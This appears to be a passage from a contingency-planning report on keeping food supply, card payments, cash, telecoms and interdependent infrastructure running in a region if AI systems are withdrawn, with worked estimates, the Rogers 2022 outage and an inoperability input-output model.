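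In 2025, criminals attacked the core digital systems of Marks and Spencer and the Co-op, which partly tested how Britain's food supply copes when such systems fail. *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found that recent shocks of this kind disrupted individual businesses while the country's overall food supply held up. One reason is that shoppers could go to another chain, which they couldn't do if every chain lost its ordering software in the same week.

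### How many days of food are in stock

Stocks give staff time to switch to manual work. According to the National Audit Office, British shops hold little or no stock beyond what is on display because storage is expensive, though manufacturers and cold stores hold some. *Rapport om lagringsförmåga och lagringsstruktur i den svenska livsmedelskedjan* (Asplund and Furu, 2023) estimates that the Swedish grocery trade holds 7 to 14 days' stock, much of it in lorries between depots and shops. *Is the UK's food supply hanging in the balance?* (Full Fact, 2013) gives a similar British figure of about 10 days for grocers' warehouse stocks, excluding some smaller retailers and foods, such as fresh produce, that skip the warehouse.

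A region that loses AI might be able to use much less than this. If the robots stop, the food in an automated depot stays where it is. People may also buy more when they hear the news. If shoppers bought an extra three days' worth of the region's food on the first day, a seven-day stock would be down to three days by the evening, and the extra food would be in the homes of those who shopped early.

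In a 2025 UK government survey cited by the National Audit Office, 66 percent of people said they had about three days' worth of non-perishable food at home that needed no cooking. Norway's civil protection agency, DSB, asks people to be able to fend for themselves for a week.

### From 600 tonnes a day to 1,070

Sphere, the relief association that sets the 15-litre water standard, plans on 2,100 kilocalories per person per day. Dry staples such as flour, rice, pasta and lentils contain about 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, so the region needs:

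2,100 ÷ 3,500 = 0.6 kg per person per day

0.6 kg × 1,000,000 people = 600 tonnes a day, or 24 lorries carrying 25 tonnes each

The 2,100-kilocalorie figure is an average for a whole population, including children, and some planners use a higher one. *Robust livsmedelsberedskap* (2025), from KSLA, Sweden's academy of agriculture and forestry, describes one study that assumes a crisis diet of 2,300 kilocalories and a government agency that recommends 3,000. Supplying those diets would take 27 and 35 lorries a day, respectively. The higher figure may be wise if many people have to do work by hand that machines did before.

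A planner could easily misread such figures. Norway, for example, wants to store 82,500 tons of grain by the end of the decade, which officials describe as three months' consumption for its 5.6 million people (Fortune, 2024). That is 164 grams per person per day, about a quarter of the 600 grams above. The reserve would replace only the grain Norwegians normally eat, so they would still need the rest of their diet from elsewhere.

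The region's real load is also heavier than 600 tonnes, because people can't stay healthy for three months on dry staples alone. Fresh food is mostly water, so it adds a lot of weight and little energy. A plain but more varied diet might look like this:

| Food | Grams per person per day | Kilocalories | Tonnes a day for the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour, rice, pasta and pulses | 500 | 1,750 | 500 |
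| Cooking oil | 20 | 175 | 20 |
| Vegetables and fruit | 300 | 105 | 300 |
| Milk | 150 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 970 | 2,120 | 970 |

Some of this food will go to the wrong places because households in some districts have more food stored than in others. Adding 10 percent to cover this gives about 1,070 tonnes a day, or 43 lorries. If the region's shops normally sell 1,800 tonnes a day, the minimum is about 60 percent of normal.

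The plan needs a separate entry for babies. A region of this size has around 10,000 children under one. If all of them depended on formula and each needed 120 grams of powder a day, they would need 1.2 tonnes a day, or 0.2% of the 600 tonnes. A plan that counted only total tonnes could therefore meet its target without delivering any formula. The same applies to the specialized products needed by people with kidney disease, severe allergies or feeding tubes. For all these products, the minimum should be the full amount normally used, from the first day. The National Audit Office reports that the UK food ministry is exploring ways to feed infants under six months in a national power cut, but received no specific funding for this in the 2025 spending review.

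Some people can't get to a shop. During the pandemic the UK government spent £200 million on 4.7 million food boxes for clinically vulnerable people, or about £43 a box. If 20,000 people in the region needed one box a week for three months, the boxes would cost about £11 million at that price.

The minimum can rise with time. Healthy adults can eat mainly staples for two weeks, so the region could start at 600 tonnes a day, plus the special foods, and reach 1,070 by the third week. Suppose the depots ship nothing for the first two days while staff work out where things are, then 300 tonnes a day for three days, and the full 600 from the sixth day. The shortage by then is:

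2 × 600 + 3 × 300 = 2,100 tonnes

If 66 percent of residents have three days' food at home, that covers about 1,200 tonnes. The other 900 tonnes must already be in shops, or in storage that people can open without a robot. Those 900 tonnes are only a day and a half of the early minimum, so a chain with a working plan for its depots doesn't need a large reserve.

Several countries hold much larger reserves, mostly of grain. Finland stores about nine months' consumption. Sweden ran down its reserves in the 1990s but has started to rebuild them, and is considering mobile mills to turn the grain into flour. Researchers cited by KSLA calculated that Sweden could supply 2,300 kilocalories per person a day for a year even with half its usual imports of food and farm supplies, at a cost of about 80 billion kronor. These stocks protect against war, failed harvests and blocked imports. If AI were withdrawn,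 the farms, mills and lorries would still be there, but there would be too few people who can decide what goes where. A few days' stock of ready-to-cook food near the shops would then be more useful than a large grain reserve.

### Simpler rules in place of optimisation

Sweden has about one grocery shop for every 3,500 people, so the region would have about 300. If each stocks 10,000 products and reorders daily, the chains make three million ordering decisions a day. People could never make that many, but they can change the system to require far fewer.

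Suppose the region cuts its range to 100 products and supplies them to 100 shops. Planners would still have to set 10,000 order quantities, one for each product in each shop. If every shop receives the same mix, scaled to the number of people it serves, they need only 100 quantities for the standard load and one multiplier for each shop. They can manage these 200 numbers in a spreadsheet.

A short product range also makes the depot's work much easier. To send many products in small amounts, workers must pick individual cases. If a case weighs 8 kilograms and a worker picks 150 an hour, moving 1,070 tonnes takes about 130 workers on seven-hour shifts. With 100 products and larger deliveries, most goods can travel as full pallets of about 700 kilograms. A forklift driver who moves 20 pallets an hour could move 140 in a shift, so 11 drivers could move the same tonnage. If workers can't enter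 a depot because of its robots, factories can send full pallets to an empty hall or straight to the shops.

Closing 200 shops would force many people to travel further, and someone would have to choose which ones stay open. Asplund and Furu think Sweden almost certainly could not keep supplying all of its roughly 3,070 grocery shops in a crisis or war, and that it would be hard to pick the most important ones regardless of chain. Denmark may find this easier because one of its chains is choosing in advance. According to sohkamyung's summary, *Danish Supermarket Chain to Establish Emergency Stores for Crisis Situations*, the chain plans emergency shops that stock extra long-life food and can open for three days without power or telecoms. It aims to have one within 50 kilometres of everyone by 2028.

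Without AI, a lorry can make fixed deliveries, following the same round on the same days with the same load. This suits food that keeps. Suppose a shop sells 100 packets of pasta a day, and its typical forecasting error is 20 packets with AI and 40 without. To run out only about one day in 40, the shop needs a margin of twice the error, so it holds 80 spare packets instead of 40. The extra pasta will sell the next day, but the shop might have to throw away extra bagged salad.

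Frequent, accurate orders therefore matter most for fresh food. IMD's *Digitalization* estimates that ordering fresh produce daily would cut the cost of spoilage by 17 percent. A region on fixed deliveries would lose such savings. It can limit waste by sending carrots, cabbages and apples instead of salad and berries, and by letting shop managers order milk themselves.

Rationing removes the need to forecast demand, which is difficult because people choose what to buy. If each person may buy 4.2 kilograms of staples a week at one named shop, a shop with 10,000 registered customers needs 42 tonnes a week. Britain supplied shops this way during the Second World War, when households registered with particular retailers.

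Registration takes weeks to organise, so purchase limits have to come first. Retailers have used them in recent shortages and can announce them in a morning. They work best from the first day, before early shoppers have bought up the stock. The National Audit Office notes that UK ministers could introduce rationing under a 2004 emergency law, but nobody has tested those powers for food.

The three rules sacrifice efficiency and choice for simplicity. Shoppers would get poorer value and a dull diet, and raspberry farmers would lose their market for a while. But the region could probably distribute 60 percent of its normal tonnage with the people it already employs.

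### What happens when someone pays

A card purchase in a shop depends on several separate jobs, and AI matters much more in one of them than in the others.

| Job | How it works | What AI does | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising the purchase | The customer's bank checks the card, the PIN and the balance | Little | The same fixed checks |
| Screening for fraud | The bank decides within a fraction of a second whether the payment looks genuine | Scores each payment against the customer's habits and known frauds | Fixed limits, lists of blocked cards, staff |
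| Clearing and settlement | Banks work out what they owe one another, then pay it, often through accounts at the central bank | Little | Ordinary software |
| Supplying cash | Vans fill cash machines and collect takings from shops | Predicts demand and plans rounds | The same amount on the same day each week |

Sandle (2026) notes in *When banking AI meets cloud failure* that banks are building AI further into their daily operations, so AI's share may grow. A bank should therefore check the entries marked "little" every year.

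Under principles that central banks and securities regulators agreed in 2012, operators of major payment systems should plan to restore critical computers within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of the day. They usually rely on a second site that runs the same software. An order to withdraw AI could cover both sites, but settlement is mostly arithmetic, so an operator should be able to keep AI out of it.

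The two-hour rule doesn't ensure that shops can take card payments. A settlement system could be working while banks refused every card payment because they could not screen for fraud.

### Stop payments, or accept some fraud

A bank that loses its AI fraud screening can stop payments until it has a replacement, or let them through under fixed limits and accept some losses. It has to choose within minutes, because customers are already waiting to pay.

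Suppose residents make one million card payments a day, worth €25 million. A limit of €200 per purchase lets through 990,000 of them, worth €21 million. Suppose also that fraud takes 0.05 percent of this value with AI and ten times as much without it:

€21 million × 0.5% = €105,000 a day, or about €9.5 million over 90 days

The loss is €9.50 per resident over three months, less than half of what the average resident spends by card in a day. Stopping payments would block €21 million of purchases every day, including most of the region's food purchases.

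The tenfold rise is a guess, and criminals would probably try harder once they heard that the screening was off. A bank can't predict the fraud rate, but a second limit, on the total each card can spend in a week, lets it calculate the most it could lose:

largest weekly loss = stolen cards in use × weekly limit per card

If 10,000 cards are stolen and each has a weekly limit of €300, losses could reach €3 million a week. Halving the limit to €150 would halve the loss, but a family of four spending €10 each a day on essentials needs €280 a week and may have only one card. Requiring the physical card and PIN does less harm to families than a lower limit and makes stolen card numbers useless in shops.

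That leaves 10,000 payments a day above €200. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 830 hours a day, the work of roughly 120 people. Most can wait, because delaying a purchase such as a sofa by a week harms nobody. Wages, benefits and payments to suppliers of chlorine or medicine are urgent, so banks should keep a list of such payments and approve them first. For transfers between accounts, a bank can let through payments to anyone the customer has paid before, and hold those to new recipients for a day while it contacts the customer.

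Fraud losses are also easier to put right than hunger. A bank can refund a customer whose card was stolen, and a government can share the bank's losses if they grow large. Accepting some fraud is clearly better than stopping payments for food, medicine and fuel, but it may be better to stop large instant transfers to strangers. Regulators' impact tolerances already allow this when continuing would do more harm.

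The survival minimum for the region might be 300,000 purchases a day, worth €10 million in total, or €10 per person. But a bank's computers can approve 990,000 payments under fixed limits as easily as 300,000. As with electricity, the sensible minimum is therefore much closer to normal than to survival. It covers every purchase under €200, as well as wages and benefits paid on time. Banks should be able to restore shop payments within a day, before people with no food at home go hungry.

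### Offline cards in the Nordic countries

Sweden has already set fixed limits in its card system to prepare for broken data links. The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) describes the central bank's October 2025 agreement with banks, card networks and shops. The scheme took effect on 1 July 2026.

When a shop's terminal can't reach the bank, the customer can still pay by inserting the card and entering the PIN. The card's chip approves the purchase, up to a limit, and the terminal saves the transaction. When the connection returns, the terminal sends the transaction to the bank, which takes the money from the customer's account (Riksbank, *Offline payments*).

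The main terms are:

- The networks' rules should allow at least 2,000 kronor (about €200) per purchase at the card issuer's risk. Several other European countries use a €200 limit.
- Each new card's chip should allow at least a week's essential purchases for a household before it has to contact the bank again.
- The scheme covers food, pharmacy products and fuel.
- Shops should be able to store offline payments for up to seven days.

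The scheme covers only adults, and customers whose bank won't let them overdraw may have a card that works only online. The scheme also excludes contactless payments, so someone who pays by phone needs to carry a card. The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) lists seven participating card issuers and says that most of their adult customers' cards are covered. The Riksbank is also studying an offline version of Swish, a popular payment app.

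Iceland made a similar change on the same day, with a limit of 50,000 krónur (roughly €350) per card, according to RegAlert's *Offline card payments* (2026). NoCash's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak* (2025) reports that, in March 2025, Denmark and Norway had such systems or were about to get them.

These schemes show that banks will accept the risk of approving purchases without their usual checks if the amounts are small. But a bank that has lost only its AI still has its data links, so it can apply the same €200 limit online, where it can also check the balance and refuse cards reported stolen. Online approval matters over three months because an offline chip stops approving purchases once it reaches its limit, and only an online approval resets it. Offline payment is therefore the reserve for the first days, in case a bank has to shut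 down its whole authorisation system to remove the AI.

### How much cash the region would need

If cards stop working altogether, people need cash. Two weeks is a reasonable period to plan for, because it gives banks time to get cards working again under fixed limits. At €10 per person per day:

€10 × 1,000,000 people × 14 days = €140 million

This assumes that each note is spent only once. In practice, shops take in cash, vans carry it to a cash centre, and the notes go back into the cash machines. If that cycle takes four days, the region needs only four days' worth of notes, or €40 million. Keeping the vans running and the machines full could therefore reduce the stock needed by €100 million. But if shops hoard their takings or the vans stop, the amount needed rises back towards €140 million.

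Many households already keep some cash. Authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland suggest keeping about €70 to €100 per person, or enough for 72 hours (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025, *Keep calm and carry cash*, a study for the European Central Bank). Sweden advises keeping enough for at least a week of food, medicines and fuel (Erie News Now, *Keep calm and carry cash*).

The Dutch advice is to keep €70 in cash at home per adult and €30 per child. In February 2026, 58 percent of Dutch consumers held that amount, according to De Nederlandsche Bank's *Majority of consumers aware of advice on cash for emergencies* (2026). If the region has 800,000 adults and 200,000 children, households would hold €62 million if everyone followed the advice. At the Dutch rate, they would hold about €36 million, close to the €40 million above, though the people with the least money would probably hold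 the least cash.

The Dutch amounts also suggest that €10 a day, which covers little more than food, is low. They come to €23 a day for an adult and less for a child. At those rates, the region would need about €290 million for two weeks if no cash were re-spent.

Demand for cash can jump even where cards still work. When a blackout hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, cash withdrawals surged in the Balearic and Canary Islands, which still had power. In the affected areas, card spending in shops fell by about 42 percent, Faella and Zamora-Pérez report. Mainland cash withdrawals over the following days were about 40 percent higher than a return to normal habits would explain. Announcing that AI will be withdrawn could also raise demand for cash, so banks should fill cash machines beforehand if they get any notice.

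Cash helps only if shops take it and people can get it. In 2025 the Riksbank's governor, Erik Thedéen, called for a law requiring sellers of essential goods to accept cash, PaySpace Magazine reports. Finland is considering cash machines that work through outages, and Austria's central bank intends to distribute cash directly to the public, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. A shop that hasn't handled cash for years also needs a till, change and staff who can count it.

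### Storing food, restarting payments

The two functions need different kinds of preparation:

| | Food | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Survival need | 600 tonnes a day | 300,000 purchases a day, worth €10 million |
| Suggested minimum | 600 tonnes a day, rising to 1,070 by the third week | 990,000 purchases a day under €200, with wages and benefits on time |
| Fallback must be running | Within about five days | Within two hours for settlement and a day for shops |
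| Stock needed at the start | 2,100 tonnes, including food at home | Almost none for cards; €40 million to €140 million in cash if they fail |
| Planning period | Three months | Three months for fixed limits; two weeks for cash |

If the depots take a week rather than five days to switch to pallets and fixed rounds, the region can cover the delay with another 600 tonnes of food, which is one more day's supply at the early minimum. Card payments can't be stockpiled. The full €140 million in cash would weigh about six tonnes in €20 notes and fit in one lorry, but it replaces cards only for as long as people can get hold of it.

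A supermarket chain can therefore settle some details after the order to withdraw AI arrives, such as which 100 products to keep. A bank has to put its limits into the payment software and test them on real cards beforehand, because it will have no time to do so while customers wait at the till.

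## Communications and the dependence of functions on one another

People need a telephone network mostly to use other services, such as ambulances, card payments and repair crews. The minimum capacity for communications therefore depends on what the other functions on the list need from the network. The network in turn needs electricity and fuel from those functions, so a planner has to set all the minimums together.

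### What AI does in a telephone network

Phone networks carry calls mostly with ordinary software. Routers, the machines that direct data through a network, exchange tables and choose paths by fixed rules. Masts use similar rules to hand a moving caller to the next mast. Both should keep working after an order to withdraw AI.

Arcep's *AI and electronic communications networks* (2025), a briefing from the French telecoms regulator, describes how operators use AI to spot failing batteries and cooling at mobile sites, sort alarms, predict traffic and switch off some frequencies during quiet hours. On fixed networks, image recognition checks technicians' photographs for faulty fibre connections. Without these tools, a network would use more electricity and engineers would find faults more slowly, but calls would still connect.

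Two estimates suggest that people still run most telecom networks, though some operators are automating further. TM Forum, an industry association, grades networks from Level 0 (manual) to Level 5 (fully autonomous). Its *Assessing CSPs' progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that more operators now say they have reached Level 4 in parts of their networks. But in a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, only 21 percent put their company at Level 3 or above overall, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. The consultancy Accenture found even less automation, with 79 percent of operators at Level 0 or 1.

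Arcep sees no sign that AI will remove people from network operations, but China Mobile reports cutting its back-end maintenance workforce by more than 30 percent after its operations centres reached Level 4 autonomy. Suppose 100 engineers used to repair 100 faults a week, and 70 remain. If AI is withdrawn and they return to the old methods, 30 faults a week go unrepaired, leaving a backlog of about 390 after 13 weeks. Customers might notice little at first, because networks have spare routes.

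AI can also leave a network in an unusual state. During a winter storm in January 2026, T-Mobile's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected. If someone had withdrawn the AI halfway through, the antennas would have stayed as the software left them. An operator needs a saved set of ordinary settings that staff can load without the AI.

### Which traffic has to get through

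The table ranks the traffic in the region of one million people. The loads, in megabits per second (Mbps), are rough assumptions for the busiest hour of a crisis.

| Rank | Traffic | Assumption | Load (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency calls | 2,000 an hour, three minutes each, so 100 at once | 10 |
| 2 | Control signals for electricity and water | 5,000 sites | 50 |
| 3 | Payment messages | 100,000 an hour | 1 |
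| 4 | Public warnings | One short message to each mast | Under 1 |
| 5 | Ordinary calls and texts | 50,000 people at once | 5,000 |
| 6 | Video | 200,000 streams | 1,000,000 |

Emergency calls come first because a few minutes' delay can kill. Control signals come next because losing them can interrupt a service for everyone. Warnings use so little capacity that their place in the order hardly matters.

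The first four kinds of traffic add up to about 62 Mbps, which one home fibre connection could carry. Ordinary calls and texts bring the total to about 0.5 percent of normal traffic. An operator short of capacity can therefore protect almost everything important by restricting video.

But a minimum of 0.5 percent of normal traffic would be a bad rule. A network with half its masts dead could still carry far more than that, while people near the dead masts could not call an ambulance. The minimum should say who can connect. For three months, the region might require that:

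- 99 percent of residents can reach an emergency operator
- every electricity and water control site has a working link, or equipment that runs safely without one
- shops and banks can exchange payment messages
- everyone within reach of the network has calls, texts and slow internet access

Slow access could mean 300 kilobits per second, the speed Japan's carriers offer in emergencies, according to de Boer's *Japan's Mobile Carriers Unite to End Network Emergency Blackouts*. If 100,000 residents used it at once, they would add 30,000 megabits per second, or about 3 percent of normal traffic.

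### Priority calls, roaming and radio

When too many people call at once, a network can connect the most important calls first. Canada's telecoms regulator, the CRTC (2025), ordered carriers to put 911 calls ahead of other internet traffic during congestion, where technically feasible. The United States gives priority to calls made by officials and essential workers, through separate services for landlines and mobiles. A third US scheme moves their circuits up the repair queue, which would help if faults piled up for months.

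During an AI withdrawal, the people who need priority may include pump operators, depot managers and bank staff who have taken over from software. Their employers should register them beforehand.

Emergency roaming lets customers of a failed network use another company's masts. Japan's five main carriers started a national scheme on 1 April 2026, as NTT DOCOMO's *Japan's Mobile Carriers Launch “JAPAN Roaming,” a Nationwide Emergency Roaming Service* (2026) announced. One mode allows only emergency calls, and the other connects phones to a rival's network automatically, according to *Major Carriers to Launch "Japan Roaming" for Disasters*. The carrier KDDI later used the scheme in parts of two cities, but it helped only people within range of another carrier's masts, BTW Media reports.

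Roaming works best when the other carriers are healthy. If they have all lost the same AI product, none may have capacity to lend.

Radio is the last resort. One broadcast transmitter can cover the whole region, and people can listen in a car or on a battery-powered set. They can learn from broadcasts where to collect water, but they can't use them to make an emergency call. Police, grid operators and repair crews can talk to each other on two-way radios, though there will never be enough for everyone. Broadcasters also need a way to receive official warnings without using the failed network. In Canada in 2022, most of one company's own radio and television stations had no way to do this.

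### The Rogers outage of July 2022

That company was Rogers, whose national network failed on 8 July 2022. More than 12 million customers lost service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the CRTC, traces the failure to an upgrade in which staff mistakenly deleted a filter from the settings of some routers at 4:43 a.m. Within 15 minutes a flood of routing data had crashed the core routers, which carried both mobile and fixed services. Rogers restored service gradually until 7 a.m. the next day, about 26 hours after the mistake.

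The July 2022 Rogers outage shows what fails when many functions share one supplier, although AI did not cause it. The examples below come from Xona Partners, City of Toronto's *Rogers Communications July 2022 Outage Impact* and Futuriom's *Rogers Comes Clean on July 8 Outage* (2022).

| Function | What failed | What still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Many Rogers customers could not reach 911 | Some calls on older 2G and 3G equipment, and from newer phones that switched carrier |
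| Public warnings | Rogers did not deliver four alerts in Saskatchewan, one of them about a dangerous person | Nothing on Rogers' mobile or cable services |
| Payments | Debit cards and transfers run by Interac, which handles about 25 million transactions a day | Cash and some credit cards |
| Health and care | Ten Toronto care homes lost access to the electronic records of more than 2,600 residents | City vaccination clinics used backup modems or paper |
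| Traffic signals | Toronto lost remote control of 630 junctions | All 2,400 signals kept running |

The traffic signals had a good fallback because each could run without instructions from the centre. Interac relied on Rogers and had no fallback for debit payments, so even a shop with another internet provider could not take a debit card. Energy companies and other utilities also lost some connections for a day, but Toronto did not mention any loss of electricity or tap water in its account, so they evidently kept running.

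Rogers also needed its own network to repair the network. Engineers reached the routers through a management system that ran over the same core, and staff called each other on Rogers phones. The company had to send its staff SIM cards from rival carriers, and took about 14 hours to find the cause. Staff had made several changes that night and did not know which one to reverse. Engineers who take over from an AI system could have to search through thousands of recent changes, so they need to be able to read the system's change log without the AI.

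Rogers's masts kept transmitting after its core network failed, so most phones stayed attached to Rogers and did not switch to another network for emergency calls. The first time a carrier has to turn off its own masts so that customers can roam, the CRTC now requires it to report on its methods. Moving all of Rogers's customers to other networks would have been hard anyway, because Rogers could not reach its customer database and more than ten million extra users might have overloaded its rivals' networks.

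Rogers later budgeted C$261 million to give its mobile service a separate core. One estimate cited by the City of Toronto puts the outage's cost to the Canadian economy at C$142 million, so the separation would pay for itself if it prevented the equivalent of two such outages. The estimate leaves out harm to people who were not Rogers customers but relied on someone who was.

### Loops between functions

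The repair problem at Rogers was a loop inside one company. Similar loops connect whole functions:

- Electricity needs communications to direct power stations and repair crews, and communications need electricity.
- In a power cut, telephone exchanges need fuel for their generators. Fuel deliveries need payments, and payments need communications.

AI creates another circular dependence wherever it helps run the infrastructure that Pendleton and colleagues say it depends on. One accident can also damage two functions directly. In February 2026, a lorry with an oversized load tore down telephone and power equipment in British Columbia, according to the CRTC's *Emergency Roaming and Mutual Assistance Reports*.

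Stocks, such as charged batteries, can prevent a loop in which one function's failure disables another that is needed to repair it. Suppose every mast in the region has a four-hour battery. At 90 percent of peak electricity supply, load shedding leaves customers on the rota without power for about 3.4 hours a day, so the masts stay on. At 80 percent, the cuts last 6.9 hours, and masts on the rota are off for almost three hours a day. Repair crews then lose phone service when repairs to the grid are most needed.

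Some dependency loops are easy to break. If a telephone exchange holds three days' fuel, the fuel company has three days to find a way to get paid. If the company agrees to deliver now and bill later, the loop no longer includes payments. The driver still needs a list of sites on paper, because the order may not arrive by phone.

### The inoperability input-output model

A planner can estimate how losses build up in a loop with the inoperability input-output model. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) credits it to Haimes and Jiang, who published it in 2001. They adapted an older model by the economist Wassily Leontief, which calculates how much each industry must produce when industries buy from one another. Inoperability means the share of a function's normal output that it can't deliver. The equation is:

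q = A\*q + c

- **c** is the direct loss in each function, before any knock-on effects.
- **A\*** is a table of numbers showing how much of one function's loss passes to another.
- **q** is the total loss in each function, including everything that comes back round the loops.

Suppose withdrawing AI directly removes 10 percent of the region's electricity and 20 percent of its communications. Electricity takes on 0.2 of any loss in communications, and communications take on 0.5 of any loss in electricity. The two equations are:

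electricity loss = 0.2 × communications loss + 10%

communications loss = 0.5 × electricity loss + 20%

*Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) gives a form of the model that works in rounds. Each round puts the latest losses back into the equations:

| Round | Electricity loss | Communications loss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 14% | 25% |
| 2 | 15% | 27% |
| 3 | 15.4% | 27.5% |
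| Final | 15.6% | 27.8% |

To get the final figures directly, put the second equation into the first:

electricity loss = 0.2 × (0.5 × electricity loss + 20%) + 10%

0.9 × electricity loss = 14%

electricity loss = 15.6%, and communications loss = 0.5 × 15.6% + 20% = 27.8%

The difference matters because the suggested minimum for electricity is 90 percent of normal at peak. A grid operator who tested the electricity fallback alone would measure a loss of 10 percent and pass. In a real withdrawal, the region would receive only 84.4 percent of its normal supply. The power cuts would last about 5.3 hours a day, longer than the batteries at the masts can last.

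To deliver 90 percent while communications have a direct loss of 20 percent, the electricity fallback must limit its own direct loss to 5 percent:

(5% + 0.2 × 20%) ÷ 0.9 = 10%

The operator therefore needs a fallback that can deliver 95 percent by itself. Reducing the grid's dependence on communications may be cheaper. If the grid had its own radio network and only 0.05 of the loss in communications carried over to it, a fallback with a direct loss of 10 percent would have a total loss of 11.3 percent, most of the way to the target.

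### Why losing AI is a hard case for the model

A withdrawal of AI can directly disrupt electricity, communications, payments and food distribution on the same day, so c has many large entries. A storm, by contrast, might hit electricity first and reach other functions only through their need for power.

When several functions suffer direct losses, the model adds up the effects. If only electricity suffered its direct loss, electricity would lose 11.1 percent in total and communications 5.6 percent. If only communications suffered its direct loss, electricity would lose 4.4 percent and communications 22.2 percent. Apart from rounding, these add up to the 15.6 and 27.8 percent above.

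Real losses are likely to be worse than the sum, because functions that lose AI together also lose some of the help they would have given each other. They may compete for the same engineers. Their fallbacks may also need one another more than the AI did. A grid operator who gives instructions by telephone depends more on the telephone network than one whose software does the work over a private link. Suppose this raises the share of communications' loss that passes to electricity from 0.2 to 0.4:

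electricity loss = (10% + 0.4 × 20%) ÷ (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 22.5%

The communications loss would rise to about 31 percent. Planners should therefore estimate A\* for how people will work during the withdrawal, using shifts without AI in which neighbouring functions also take part.

Trade figures are a poor guide to how much functions depend on one another, because they measure only what industries pay each other. A power company's telephone bill is a tiny part of its costs, even if the company can't restart the grid without telephones.

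The model also has more general limits:

- **It is linear.** Each extra percentage point of loss does the same harm as the one before. *A framework for modeling interdependencies among households, businesses, and infrastructure systems* (2020) notes that real production can involve non-linear factors that are hard to describe this way. If both shares in the example were 0.9, the model would give electricity a loss of 147 percent, which is impossible.
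- **It uses averages.** Losing 20 percent of home internet connections would hardly affect a grid operator. Losing the same number of connections at substations might be a disaster.
- **It has no thresholds.** A water network may work at 53 percent of normal supply and fail at 50 percent, and masts on four-hour batteries survive a 3.4-hour power cut but not a 5.3-hour one.
- **The basic equation has no stocks.** It passes a loss on in full, even if the next function has three days' fuel.

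Economists have also questioned whether the model is new. Dietzenbacher and Miller argued in 2015 that it is Leontief's model with each loss divided by normal output, as *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) explains. The division doesn't change the results, but a planner who already has a Leontief model of the economy doesn't need a second model. Computable general equilibrium models are more elaborate and can represent substitution and non-linear effects, but they need more data and assumptions.

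The inoperability model can still help planners find which links to examine first. A planner can double each number in A\* in turn and see which change raises the losses most. To set the final levels, the planner needs a method that accounts for thresholds and stocks.

### Matching each fallback to its weakest input

A fallback can't deliver more than its scarcest essential input allows:

deliverable output = the smallest of (the fallback's own capacity) and (the output that each essential input can support)

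Suppose a waterworks has enough operators to deliver 70 percent of its normal supply, but enough electricity for only 50 percent. It can deliver only 50 percent, which is below the 53 percent the network needs to function. Training more operators would not increase the supply. The waterworks needs a protected electricity supply, or a generator with enough fuel.

Stocks relax the rule for as long as they last, so planners need to separate the inputs that a function can store from those it can't:

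| Function | Inputs that must arrive continuously | Inputs it can store |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Communications | Fuel, spare parts |
| Communications | Electricity, beyond a few hours of battery power | Generator fuel, spare equipment |
| Drinking water | Electricity | Treatment chemicals, generator fuel |
| Food distribution | Communications | Diesel, staple foods |
| Payments | Electricity, communications | Cash, for a limited time |

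Staff belong in the left-hand column for every function.

The planner can then check whether each function's inputs support its proposed level. If they don't, the planner lowers the function to what its weakest input allows, checks everything that depends on it, and repeats this until the levels stop changing. Any function now below its minimum needs more of the input that limits it before it needs extra capacity elsewhere.

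A waterworks with two weeks' stock already has chlorine on its three-month list, but the list doesn't say how much the supplier must deliver. Suppose the waterworks runs at 53 percent of normal, so it needs 53 percent of its usual chlorine, but deliveries have fallen to 30 percent. The other 23 percent has to come from stock. Two weeks' normal supply would then last:

14 days ÷ 0.23 = about 61 days

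That is a month short of the three-month planning period. The waterworks could increase its stock to 21 days' normal supply. If it keeps only 14 days' stock, the supplier must deliver at least 38 percent of its normal amount throughout the three months.

The same calculation works for generator fuel. If an exchange has three days' fuel and could face a two-week power cut, fuel delivery goes on the list, and so does anything the fuel depot needs but can't store. The search can stop at any input that the function has enough of to last the whole planning period, because a failure further up that supply chain wouldn't affect the function until the period was over.

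## Checking that the capacity exists, and who can require it

A utility can write in its plan that 35 operators will run the pumps by hand, even if fewer than 35 people still know how. A planned level of service is only a target until somebody checks the people, equipment and stocks behind it. Shelby argues that a fallback on paper is not a control unless the firm has resourced it. Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" if AI replaced a manual process and the firm then closed that process down or let it decline. Such a firm depends completely on the AI, whatever it has recorded in its register, and Shelby thinks it should treat this discovery as one of its most serious findings.

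### What to inspect

An inspector can check much of a fallback without switching anything off.

| Item | What the inspector should see | How it often turns out to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Names and phone numbers for every shift | The same people appear in two plans |
| Skills | The date each person last did the job without AI | Certificates date from before the AI arrived |
| Tools | Controls and software that start with AI and outside networks off | The software needs a licence check over the internet |
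| Records | Current maps, settings and customer lists, on paper or an unconnected computer | The copies are two years old |
| Stocks | Fuel, chemicals and parts, counted in the store | The plan counts a delivery that has not arrived |
| Contracts | A quantity and a date that hold when every customer asks at once | The supplier has promised the same lorry to ten utilities |
| Authority | Someone on each shift who may switch the AI off | Only the chief executive may, and it is 2 a.m. |

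Tools can fail in ways that aren't apparent from a plan. Crowell & Moring advise operators to look for recovery procedures that depend on licensing servers or the business network. The Australian Signals Directorate says that plant computers often share login services, backups and clock signals with office systems. It also tells operators to keep a printed copy of the plan for isolating their systems and decide beforehand what will trigger each step.

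Records need a further check if an AI agent could edit them. Perez proposes that institutions keep offline copies of essential records where the agent can't access them, and test that they can restore the records from those copies. Otherwise an operator who takes over from a faulty agent might run pumps on settings the agent had changed.

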